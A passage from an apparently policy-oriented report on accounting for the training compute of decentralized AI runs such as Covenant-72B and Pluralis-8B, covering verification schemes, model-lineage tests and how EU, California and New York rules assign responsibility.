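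Finding the disputed operation doesn't take long. Covenant-72B's pre-training had about 186,000 inner steps. The referee can check whether the contractors still agreed halfway through, then keep halving the remaining stretch, and find the first step where they differ within 18 comparisons. Most of the extra computation comes from having at least two contractors do the whole job. At least one of them must be honest, because contractors who agree on a false result never trigger a dispute. Their machines also have to produce results that match bit for bit, so Verde needs software that makes them do the arithmetic in the same order.

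Like TOPLOC, Verde checks correct execution, and an accountant who knows exactly which operations a contractor performed can count them. The second contractor's work adds nothing to the model, so a ledger would list it separately. Lidin and colleagues object that systems of this kind can only confirm calculations prescribed in advance. Gauntlet instead leaves contributors free to use more data or better settings. An organizer who allows this may get a better model, but loses a precise record of how much computation the training took.

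### Proving a training history

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to convince an outsider that somebody trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints along the way and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some of the stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and checks that the result is close to the recorded checkpoint. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Jia and colleagues hoped that producing a false history would take at least as much computation as producing an honest one.

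Later research showed that forging a proof can take much less computation than honest training. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because honest machines round differently, and it checks only part of the training history. A forger can exploit both the tolerance and the gaps in checking. Fang and colleagues, including several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, published their findings in 2023 in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

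Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then proposed proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer has to show which data produced the model, and this also gives the verifier a basis for calculating the compute. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance so that it can't later choose random numbers to fit a false history. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen, though this effect fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore test, without repeating the training, whether the trainer used a batch of text between two checkpoints. Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text relies on much the same effect. The researchers report that their methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

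All of this depends on the trainer keeping the right records and handing them over. Covenant-72B's records would have covered only part of what a verifier needs to repeat one contributor's round:

| Needed for a re-run | Where it was |
|---|---|
| Weights at the start of the round | Published checkpoints, plus the accepted updates since the last one |
| Text | Prepared files in shared cloud storage, assigned to each contributor |
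| Training settings | Published, but contributors could change their own |
| Optimizer state | The contributor's machine |
| Backlog of unsent changes | The contributor's machine |

The last two items, the optimizer's two averages and the backlog, together take up about 870 GB per contributor at 32 bits per number, over 400 times the size of the update the contributor sent. Without them, a verifier would have to start some rounds earlier, with the averages and backlog empty, and accept a less exact match.

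A round took 20 minutes on a machine with eight B200s, and the run had roughly 105,000 accepted updates. If 5 percent of them were false, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false update. Repeating those 60 rounds would take 20 hours on one such machine. A verifier could therefore test a whole run for widespread cheating with very little hardware compared with the run itself, provided that contributors had saved their optimizer states and backlogs.

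### Public records as evidence

Open runs may leave outsiders more evidence than a private laboratory does. A laboratory that releases a model usually publishes the final weights and whatever it chooses to write about them. Its internal records may be excellent, but an inspector would need the power to demand them. *Covenant-72B* came with intermediate checkpoints, and other participants could read the contributors' stored updates.

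With these files, an accountant could test for unrecorded training between two checkpoints. They would start from the earlier checkpoint, combine the accepted updates of each round as the run did, and check whether the result matches the later checkpoint. If somebody had trained the model further in between and left no update, the two would differ. The test requires no training and none of the contributors' private data. The updates for 100 rounds come to about 3.4 terabytes. Templar-1B's organizers planned for the same procedure because they saved full checkpoints only occasionally and let newcomers catch up by applying the stored updates. But an accountant couldn't tell from this test how much training went into each update.

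The test also requires that the updates still exist, and the Bittensor blockchain, which both runs relied on, doesn't store them. For Templar-1B, it held the payment scores and the keys for reading each contributor's cloud storage. Contributors set up that storage themselves, so they could presumably delete an update once they no longer needed it for payment. The blockchain would then still show that an account had earned something, but not what it had computed. Storing a 32-byte fingerprint of each accepted update on the blockchain would take only about 3 MB for all of Covenant-72B. The fingerprints could confirm that a surviving file is the original, but they couldn't be used to recover a deleted one.

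Even the official record of a training run can depend on one party. On Bittensor, several validators can score contributors, and each has to put up money as a guarantee of honest behavior. For Templar-1B, however, the validator with the most money at stake supplied both the checkpoints and the list of top contributors.

Records kept for payment also leave out any work the payments don't cover. Outsiders have only the team's own account of Covenant-72B's offline fine-tuning, and they would not be able to see trial runs on the organizer's hardware either.

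The public evidence is therefore most useful when organizers want others to check their runs. An organizer who wanted to understate a run's compute could use the same training methods with an invited group, keep the updates private and publish only the final weights. Outsiders would then know no more about the run than about a laboratory's model, and would probably find it harder to identify someone to ask for the records.

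## Tracing a model back to its base

Even a complete record of a training run leaves out the compute used to train its base model, which is often most of the total. Anyone estimating the total therefore has to identify the base model, and the easiest way is to read what the developer says about it.

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, lets developers name a model's base in a tag and give other details in a model card, a document with no fixed form. The tag also gives the kind of derivation, such as fine-tuning, merging several models, or quantization (rounding the weights to fewer bits). Both the tag and the card are optional. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the platform has no way of verifying what developers enter.

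*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30 percent of the site's 1.5 million models had a parent listed. A blank parent field can mean that the developer started from random weights or that nobody filled it in, and the accountant can't tell which.

Studies disagree about how many models have model cards. Horwitz and colleagues write in one place that over 50 percent of models have no card and in another that over 60 percent have none. A few months later, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reported cards for 67 percent of 1.86 million models. It also reported that cards are getting shorter and more often consist of templates and automatically generated text, so the higher share of models with cards may not mean much more information.

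Even when a developer names the base, the amount of further training is usually missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, of about 98,000 models, about 39 percent name their datasets, 25 percent give training settings, and only 19 models in total state their energy consumption. Some derived models don't need a compute figure, because quantization adds practically no training compute. Laufer and colleagues describe the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, in which 13 of the 18 models made directly from the base are quantizations. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 16 percent of Hugging Face downloads to models made by continued pre-training, which can add a large amount of compute.

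Declarations can also be wrong. Someone may re-upload a model under a new name and leave out the source. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have pre-trained its own, to get around the license. A compute cap that counted the base model's training would give developers another reason to hide the base model. Anyone accounting for compute therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word.

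### Comparing the weights

Continued training changes the base model's weights gradually, so much of their arrangement survives. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results the layer combines. The order of these units does not affect what the model does. It comes from the random numbers at the start of pre-training, and ordinary training tends to preserve it. If unit 17 of a layer responds to a certain pattern in the base model, unit 17 of the same layer in a fine-tuned version will probably respond to something similar.

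*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. In each layer, the test matches the hidden units of one model one-to-one with those of the other, making the weights of paired units as similar as possible. It then checks whether the pairs follow the original order. If a layer has five units, two related models should give the pairing 1-1, 2-2, 3-3, 4-4, 5-5, while unrelated models give a random pairing, which has a 1 in 120 chance of being in perfect order. Real layers have far more units (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B), and the test combines the results from all layers. It produces a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well.

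The researchers applied the test to 21 models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama, comparing all 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, each with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could represent. They also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and the test did not identify them as related. The test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

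One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, which is 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2. By the 6ND estimate, that took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, half the compute used for INTELLECT-1. Most fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens, so a model's base should normally be easy to recognize from the model's weights.

This version of the test requires both models to have the same architecture, but Zhu and colleagues also developed one that works across architectures. In many language models, every hidden unit has two separate sets of incoming weights. The test matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using the outputs of each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. The resulting values were tiny for all related pairs, even when the researchers replaced a layer and trained the replacement from scratch. These values are not mathematically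 guaranteed to be p-values, but for unrelated models they spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would.

Layer-by-layer tests can also show which parts of a model come from another. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers the smaller one's 28 probably came from.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) takes a different approach, comparing patterns in products of weight matrices. On small benchmarks, its score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independent models. It also correctly classified ten public models, three related to LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated. These results are encouraging, but ten models are too few to estimate how often the method would fail across a whole repository.

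### Parent, child or sibling

A positive result from these tests shows that two models are related, but not how. INTELLECT-2 would presumably test positive against its base QwQ-32B, the Qwen 2.5 model that QwQ was built on, and every other model fine-tuned from either of them. Someone adding up INTELLECT-2's training compute who mistook another relative for its base could leave out a whole stage of training or count one that never went into the model.

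A third model from the same family can help show which of two models is the parent of the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026) calls this third model a witness and relies on separate fine-tunes of one parent usually changing its weights in unrelated directions. Suppose B and W are both fine-tunes of A and have moved equally far from it. Measured at A, the directions to B and W are about 90 degrees apart. Measured at B, the directions to A and W are only about 45 degrees apart, because moving from B to W means moving partly back towards A. The wider angle at A suggests that A is the parent. If the witness had been trained from B instead, the wider angle would be at B, and the test would wrongly pick B as the parent.

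Another method, MoTHer, reconstructs a whole family tree of models. According to Ogawa and colleagues, it links models whose weights are close together and infers which model descends from which using the distribution of their weights, in particular the number of extreme values.

Ogawa and colleagues build trees without looking at the weights. They use the log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model considers a given text. For every pair of models f and m, and every fine-tuning task τ, they calculate

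δ = average of (log-likelihood under m − log-likelihood under f)

over examples of the task. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on law. Going from the mathematics model to the final one, δ is clearly positive for law and near zero for mathematics. Going from the base to the final model, it is positive for both, and in the reverse direction it is negative. The mathematics model is therefore the best candidate for the parent. The software scores all the pairs in this way and picks the tree with the highest total.

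On 25 trees, most of them with seven models, the method found the right parent 74 percent of the time when it could use the actual fine-tuning examples. Guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time. If errors were independent, the method would get all three links of a three-link chain right only about 40 percent of the time. The experiment was also easier than tracing real models, because the researchers knew the original base and all the tasks, and no model in the tree was missing. A decentralized run that continues pre-training on general web text has no such list of tasks.

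A list of likely ancestors could be more useful for a ledger than a single guess at the parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, with derivation chains of up to three steps.

### Testing through outputs alone

If a developer offers a model only as an online service, an outsider can't compare weights, but can still ask questions. Nikolić and colleagues send the same random prompts to the suspect model and to a candidate base, and record only the first token of each reply. Their measure of similarity is

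μ = number of matching first tokens ÷ number of prompts

Unrelated models can also agree often. Two of the pre-trained models in the researchers' collection matched on 64 percent of prompts. The researchers therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models. They report that the suspect derives from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with any control.

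The evaluation covered two collections totaling over 600 models, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Precision is the share of reported derivations that are real, and recall is the share of real derivations that the test finds.

| Prompts | Larger models (1–4 billion parameters): precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models (under 1 billion): precision | Smaller models: recall |
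|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test finds more real derivations but also detects similarities that have other causes, such as training on similar text. The controls matter even more, and with only four chosen at random, precision fell to 55 percent for the larger models and below 10 percent for the smaller ones.

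These error rates are acceptable for deciding which models to investigate, but too high for filling in a ledger automatically. A false positive would count pre-training that never went into the developer's model, and a miss would leave out the base model's compute. *Stemma* (2026) also needs only text replies from the suspect model and the source model's next-token scores, which anyone can compute for an open-weight base. Both methods assume that the developer hasn't adapted the model to avoid the test.

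### Traces of training order

A model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a suspect model descends from a particular base model. They take a random sample of the base's training text, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each piece, and check whether pieces from later in the base's training score higher. Developers normally shuffle their training text, so a model with no connection to the base's training run should show no such pattern, even if it trained on the same text in a different order.

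The pattern is faint, with correlations between about 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it detectable. A small correlation r in a sample of n pieces is about r × √n standard deviations from chance. A correlation of 0.01 is only 1 standard deviation from chance over 10,000 pieces, which could easily be luck, but 10 standard deviations over a million pieces.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from two families with published training data, Pythia and OLMo. All but six gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. Four of the exceptions were the smallest Pythia models in the test. Three of those four had become much worse at predicting the original kind of text, so fine-tuning had damaged the models as well as the trace. The test also found that one commonly used Pythia model seems to have been trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation lists (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

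The trace survives a lot of further training, although it becomes harder to find. An OLMo model trained on 544 billion more tokens still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with 64 million tokens of test text. Another, trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, gave a p-value only below 10⁻⁴ with 256 million tokens of test text. Training on those 2.3 trillion tokens took nearly 10²³ FLOP, more than all of INTELLECT-1's training. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 million tokens takes about three hours on one A100 at its rated speed, but buying that many tokens' worth of queries from an online service could be expensive.

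Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training text, let alone its order, which is the main obstacle to using the test. A developer can still run it privately, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of just one part of the text, such as the Wikipedia articles. The text and its order are easier to get for permissionless runs. Covenant-72B's text was in shared storage and the validator assigned it round by round, so an accountant who had saved the assignments could presumably test whether later models descend from Covenant-72B.

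Researchers can also test text whose source is unknown. They repeat the last part of the base model's training several times with the data in a different order, then check whether the text fits the original better than the copies. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but in a quarter of the trials it was above 0.06. In experiments with very small models, this method stopped working once the suspect model had been trained further on 1 percent as much text as the base. Another method, which looks for phrases from the training text, takes less compute but needs several hundred thousand tokens. Neither method seems practical for routine accounting.

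### Where lineage becomes hard to follow

Long further training weakens the evidence of which base a model came from, but it also makes the base a smaller share of the model's total training compute. If the later training used fifty times as much compute as the base, leaving out the base would understate the total by only about 2 percent.

Merging is a bigger problem, because a merged model can have several parents. Kuditipudi and colleagues included models made by averaging several fine-tunes of the same base, and those fine-tunes all lead back to one training run. When the parents come from different families or had different amounts of further training, the accountant has to find each parent before deciding how to add up their compute. Ogawa and colleagues leave merges out because a tree allows only one parent per model. Horwitz and colleagues propose an atlas in the form of a graph, where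 a model can have any number of parents. They find that merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among image models.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can learn much of the teacher's behavior without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent if it started from its own random weights, and Thakur and Khoury's score likewise separated distilled models from true descendants. These results are correct about the weights, but they give anyone accounting for compute no link to the teacher. An output test might find a resemblance, but similar training text could equally explain it.

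Some distilled models inherit weights from their teacher. Zhu and colleagues found a clear match between GPT-2 and its distilled version, DistilGPT-2, presumably because the student started from some of the teacher's layers. When a student inherits no weights, the only good evidence of distillation is the developer's own records or the teacher's query logs. A rule could require developers to declare the teacher's compute, but the student's weights would not show whether they had complied.

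### From relationship to amount

A lineage test can show that one model descends from another, but not how many FLOP of training separate them or who did that training. Llemma and the chat model Vicuna both descend from Llama 2. Vicuna's fine-tuning presumably took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train Llemma, yet for both models the test gave p-values too small for the software to represent. The weights also contain no record of who changed them. If five groups take turns training a model and publish only the last version, a test will link it to the original base but won't show that five groups were involved.

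It is tempting to use the distance between two sets of weights as a measure of the training between them. Even for deciding whether models are related, the raw distance can mislead. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some related models were farther apart than unrelated ones, and they got reliable results only by comparing each distance with those for randomly reordered copies. As a measure of compute it would be worse, because the settings of a run affect distance and compute differently:

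| Change to a run | Effect on compute | Effect on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate | None | Roughly halves it |
| Double the text per step, with the same number of steps | Doubles it | Little |
| Generate more rollouts and discard them | Raises it | None |
| Average the weights with another released model | Almost none | Can be large |

The learning rate alone can severely distort the result. Covenant-72B's peak learning rate in fine-tuning was less than a twentieth of its peak in pre-training. At those peak rates, a fine-tuning step moved the weights less than a twentieth as far as a pre-training step, although each token took the same compute in both phases.

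The data affect how far the weights move because they determine how consistently the training steps point in the same direction. If 10,000 equal steps all go in the same direction, the weights end up 10,000 step lengths away. If the directions are random, the expected distance is about √10,000, or 100 step lengths. Real training falls somewhere in between, depending on how consistent the text is and how much of it the model has already learned. The fading of training-order traces presumably depends on the same things, so it is no better as a measure of how much training took place.

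Distance could still help check a declaration. If an organizer reports 1,000 steps at a given learning rate, there is a rough limit to how far the weights can have moved. A much larger movement would mean the run was longer, the learning rate was higher, or somebody merged in another model. A small movement would not show that the run was small.

### Models without a complete set of weights

Pluralis is working on models whose weights nobody could compare with another model's. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which participants train and run a model together, but no participant ever holds all of it. The purpose is commercial. If contributors could download the finished model, they could use it without paying, and there would be no income to share among the people who supplied the hardware.

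As in Pluralis-8B, each participant holds one stage of the model. Someone could leave and rejoin many times, collect a different stage on each visit, and put them together. To prevent this, the system occasionally changes neighboring stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies a number by 2 and the next multiplies it by 5, for a combined factor of 10. The system changes the first factor to 8 and the second to 1.25, which still gives 10. But someone who combined the old first stage with the new second stage would get 2.5. In the real system, the factors are large matrices and the changes are random.

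Long and colleagues tested this method on small released models from the Qwen and Llama families. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text practically as well as before. The method added 1.6 percent to training time. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched stages took at least 60 percent as many tokens as training one from scratch. Since the method worked on released models, a group could presumably start from public weights and produce a descendant that nobody can download.

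An outsider would then have no file in which to count the parameters or compare the hidden units, but could still test the model's outputs if the network sells access to it. Code and training data can stay public in this design, so it might still be possible to search for traces of training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues got low p-values from such a search even when they simulated a service that returns only text. But the search would require the training order of the suspected base, which its developer has probably not published. The accountant would most likely have to compare replies, using methods whose published error rates come from models with at most 4 billion parameters.

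## Deciding who answers for a run

A model's weights don't identify the people who trained it, so whoever keeps a ledger needs another way to decide who is responsible. A decentralized run has several candidates, who differ in whether they control enough of the run to obey a compute cap and whether they know enough about it to fill in a ledger entry.

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
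| Base developer | Whether to release the weights, but nothing that happens to them later | The base model's compute, but rarely who trains it further |
| Protocol author | The rules for communication, scoring and payment | How the system works, but not always who is using it |
| Organizer | The starting weights, the data, the length of the run and often who may join | Nearly everything a ledger needs, except contributors' legal names |
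| Validator | Whose work enters the model | The submitted work and its scores |
| Contributor | Its own machines | Its own work, plus whatever the run makes public |
| Token holder (owner of the cryptocurrency that pays contributors) | Where payments go, and sometimes a vote on the rules | Public records |
| Publisher | Whether others can get the weights, and on what terms | The finished file and whatever the organizer passes on |
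| Deployer (a company that offers the model to users) | Who uses the model | Its users, but little about the training |

The organizer is the obvious first choice to answer for a run, because it decides in advance how many tokens to process and then receives the records. A deployer is usually easier to find because it wants customers, but it appears only after training ends, which is too late for a cap.

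Base developers know how much compute went into their own models, so a ledger needs them for that figure, but they don't control how others train those models further. Alibaba couldn't have stopped Prime Intellect from training QwQ-32B further to make INTELLECT-2, because the model's Apache license had already given everyone permission. Holding Alibaba responsible for INTELLECT-2 would in practice mean holding it responsible for releasing a model at all. A government could decide to do that, but it would be regulating open weights rather than decentralized training.

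Contributors are harder to judge because their shares vary widely. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and had 16.9 accepted contributors in an average round. A contributor that was accepted in every round would have supplied about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as the entire Pluralis-8B run used. The 330 contributor nodes in the Pluralis run provided at most 70 percent of its capacity, so an average node supplied less than 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one A100 could do in two and a half days at its rated speed. It would be odd to treat the owner of one gaming card as the developer of a language model. Someone who supplies eight B200s for three months is presumably running a business and could at least be expected to keep records.

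### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI filled several of these roles. Its staff helped design the optimizer and the scoring system, planned the run, fine-tuned the model offline and published the checkpoints under an Apache license. *Covenant-72B* lists their names and an email address, so a regulator could easily have found someone to contact.

To count the contributors, the company searched the blockchain and found at least 70 participant IDs. *Covenant-72B* presents this count as a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, because an ID on the Bittensor blockchain can change owners. However, one company can also hold several IDs, which would make the count too high. The payment rules made this less likely by giving people a reason to enter their hardware as one strong contributor, but they don't rule it out. We therefore don't know whether the run had more or fewer than 70 participants.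 A ledger that used these IDs would need to record who held each one and when, but the blockchain shows only that the controlling key changed.

Contributors who are anonymous on the blockchain may still be identifiable through the companies they use. Cloudflare presumably has billing details for their storage accounts. Few people own eight B200s, so many contributors probably rented them from a cloud company that knows who pays the bill. An investigator with legal powers in the right countries could probably identify much of the network from these records, but it would be slow because each account would have to be traced separately.

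### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis kept far more of this information itself. The Authorizer, the service that admitted machines, had a permanent database of contributor accounts that listed each account's machines, with their roles, assigned stages and recent activity. The Authorizer assigned the stages, so contributors couldn't choose their own. Pluralis could exclude a single machine or everything that belonged to one identity, and it could change the hardware requirements and the limits on joining during the run.

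A separate program, the Health Monitor, compared the machines present with the admission records to find any that were unauthorized or serving the wrong stage. It also checked signatures to catch forged training reports. Together, the two systems come close to what a regulator would ask an organizer to keep, but they tie machines to accounts, not to people with verified names. We also can't tell from the 330 nodes how many people took part. Only 208 internet addresses were admitted, so some people probably ran several machines.

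The introduction to *Agora* presents a system in which no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster. Pluralis acknowledges, however, that this run couldn't work without its own machines, and that matters more for a ledger. Although volunteers owned most of the hardware, ownership is a poor test of responsibility if the owners can change the run only by leaving it.

### The quarrel over Bittensor

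Covenant AI designed and published Covenant-72B, but it didn't control Bittensor, the network that paid the contributors. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task, token and an owner responsible for running it. The network creates new tokens, called emissions, and divides them among the subnets. Covenant AI had three subnets and trained the model on subnet 3.

On 9 April 2026, a month after the company presented the model, founder Sam Dare announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare called the promise that nobody controls the network a lie and blamed its co-founder Jacob Steeves. He accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its community channels, deprecating its infrastructure without agreement, and visibly selling tokens during conflicts to pressure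 the company.

Steeves replied the next day, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports his answers. He said he had no ability to suspend emissions. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running, and this changed the emissions just as anyone's trading does. He said the sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had put into Dare's teams, and that in his position he couldn't avoid being seen. He had temporarily removed Dare's ability to delete posts, which Steeves described as honest criticism. He said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

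The two accounts of the emissions may both be partly true. On Bittensor, a large holder can reduce a subnet's income by selling the subnet's token, without any special privilege, and this may feel much like a suspension to the subnet's owner. It is less clear how sales as small as those Steeves described could have had a large effect, unless other holders sold when they saw him selling. Nobody had independently confirmed Covenant's allegations as of April, according to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*.

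Steeves did not respond to Dare's broader claim that Steeves effectively controls the three people who can change the network. The documents support part of this claim. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, protocol changes go through a master account that needs the keys of the Triumvirate, three key holders at the Opentensor Foundation, and there is no on-chain voting today. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* adds that two of the three keys are enough, that the key holders are employees of the foundation, and that the foundation hasn't disclosed their names. Steeves was the foundation's chief executive until February 2026 and is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which operates the machines that produce the blockchain's blocks.

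So a very small group can change Bittensor, and Steeves has had close ties to it. This doesn't prove that he tells the key holders what to do, and outsiders can't check because the key holders are anonymous. Strangely, we can name the organizer of an open training run and the network's co-founder in this dispute, but not the people with the most formal power over the blockchain.

The quarrel matters less than it seems to for deciding who a compute ledger should list as having trained Covenant-72B. The Triumvirate could have disrupted the payments by altering or pausing the blockchain, but it had no role in choosing the model's size, data or number of tokens. Covenant AI made those decisions and took the model with it when it left. The network's key holders resemble a bank or cloud company that can interrupt a customer's project but did not create it.

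The events that followed are harder to record. According to *Teutonic Is Live*, a post on the Bittensor community site TAO Daily, Steeves rebuilt subnet 3 within days, with a new name and mechanism, and announced that it would train a trillion-parameter model. If that is right, a ledger that identified organizers by subnet number would have listed his run under Covenant AI, and Steeves would have gone from infrastructure to organizer in less than a week.

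### Providers under the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 3 defines a provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. This definition fits an organizer that publishes its model, but not contributors who only supply hardware.

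In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines, not binding on courts, on how it reads these terms. When a collaboration or consortium develops a model, the Commission will usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case and may choose the consortium itself. Someone who uploads a model to a repository run by another company, such as Hugging Face, remains the provider, so the duties don't pass to the host. Under this reading, the AI Alliance would probably be the provider of a Project Tapestry model, since it coordinates the members and integrates their work.

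The guidelines also define a general-purpose model, roughly, as one that was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Covenant-72B's training compute was almost five times that threshold, and Pluralis-8B's was about a third of it. So if Covenant AI's model is on the European market, the company is most likely its provider.

The practical consequences are small. Providers normally have to document the compute they used, which is the information needed to track it. But Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source license from this requirement, as long as their weights and architecture are public and they don't pose systemic risk. Their providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Covenant AI published enough for outsiders to calculate the FLOP, but under the exemption the next organizer of an open model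 wouldn't have to.

The exemption no longer applies above 10²⁵ FLOP, because the act presumes that such models pose systemic risk. The threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which under recital 111 covers activities intended to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning seems to count too. The recital doesn't explicitly state whether the total carries over when one developer hands a model to another.

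### The one-third test

For such handovers, the Commission uses an indicative threshold of a third of the original model's training compute to decide when the second developer becomes a provider in its own right. A group that uses more than that to modify a model is the provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification. If it uses less, it normally isn't a provider.

Meta's LLaMA-2-70B took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a group that continued its training would become a provider at a third of that, 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Of the decentralized runs with published sizes, only Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B used that much compute, and Consilience 40B only barely did. Fine-tuning rarely uses enough compute to reach the threshold. An outside group that repeated the fine-tuning of Covenant-72B would have used about one seventy-fifth of the pre-training compute, and would have needed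 25 times that amount to become a provider.

If a modifier can't know or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. This is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, about seven times the compute of Covenant-72B, and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modification as large as the Pluralis run would be very close to the lower figure. Pluralis measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, which is just below it, but the total is about 3.4 × 10²², just above it, if we also count the forward passes that its workers repeated to save memory.

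The test makes sense for the purpose it was written for. Thousands of companies fine-tune models for their own use, and the Commission didn't want each of them to file paperwork about a model it had barely changed. It works less well as a measure of how much capability somebody has added, because a fixed fraction gets larger with the base model. On a base of 10²⁶ FLOP, a group could add 3 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider, three times the amount at which the act presumes systemic risk in a new model. The Commission calls the criterion indicative, so it could still step in, but nobody would have had a duty to report the run. (What happens when many such modifications follow one another is a problem for the ledger as a whole.)

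### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, defined as persons who have trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model. A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting a model's training into a large run and a series of updates. It is less clear from this sentence alone whether the count includes a run by someone else. But the definition of a frontier developer also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A group that adds only 10²⁴ operations to a downloaded model trained with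 2 × 10²⁶ would therefore most likely not be a frontier developer, even though its model would be above the threshold.

The same wording leaves it unclear whether an organizer has "used" the chips' computing power if volunteers own all of them. I think a court would probably say yes, because the organizer decides what the chips compute and gets the result, but no court has had to rule on this. No contributor would meet the definition alone, since each supplies only a fraction of the operations.

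SB 53 also sets duties by revenue. Every frontier developer has to publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Kryś and colleagues put the total raised by the best-known decentralized training startups at about $145 million in mid-2025. A decentralized run could therefore pass 10²⁶ operations without its organizer having to publish a framework.

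New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has become much more like California's law since the legislature first passed it in June 2025. That version identified large developers by their spending on compute and also covered some models distilled from frontier models. Amendments in early 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and aligned most of the other definitions with California's. New York's law still differs in some ways, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. For a decentralized run, the outcome is nearly the same as under California's law, and if anything narrower, because the main duties fall on companies with more revenue than any organizer in this field seems to have.

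### The same rules without an organizer

All of these rules depend on identifying a person or body that made the important decisions. Suppose a run has none. Somebody publishes a program under a pseudonym, machines find one another through a shared directory, the contributors' own software scores the work, and every participant has the weights at the end.

| Rule | With a named organizer | Without one |
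|---|---|---|
| EU provider | The organizer, if it places the model on the market | Perhaps the group as a whole, or nobody |
| EU one-third test | Compares the organizer's added compute with the base | The sum can be calculated, but it belongs to no one |
| SB 53 | The organizer, above 10²⁶ operations | Whoever initiated the run, if anyone can identify them |
| RAISE Act | The organizer, if its revenue is high enough | Almost certainly nobody |

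The European definition of a provider can cover a group, since it includes any "other body" and the Commission accepts that a consortium may be the provider. But the members of a consortium have agreed to work together, and people who ran the same program for a week without exchanging a message may not even count as a collaboration. The act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a leaderless project that gave its weights away could argue that it has none. A provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative there in writing if its model poses systemic risk, even if the model is open, but nobody in a leaderless run would have the authority to sign the appointment.

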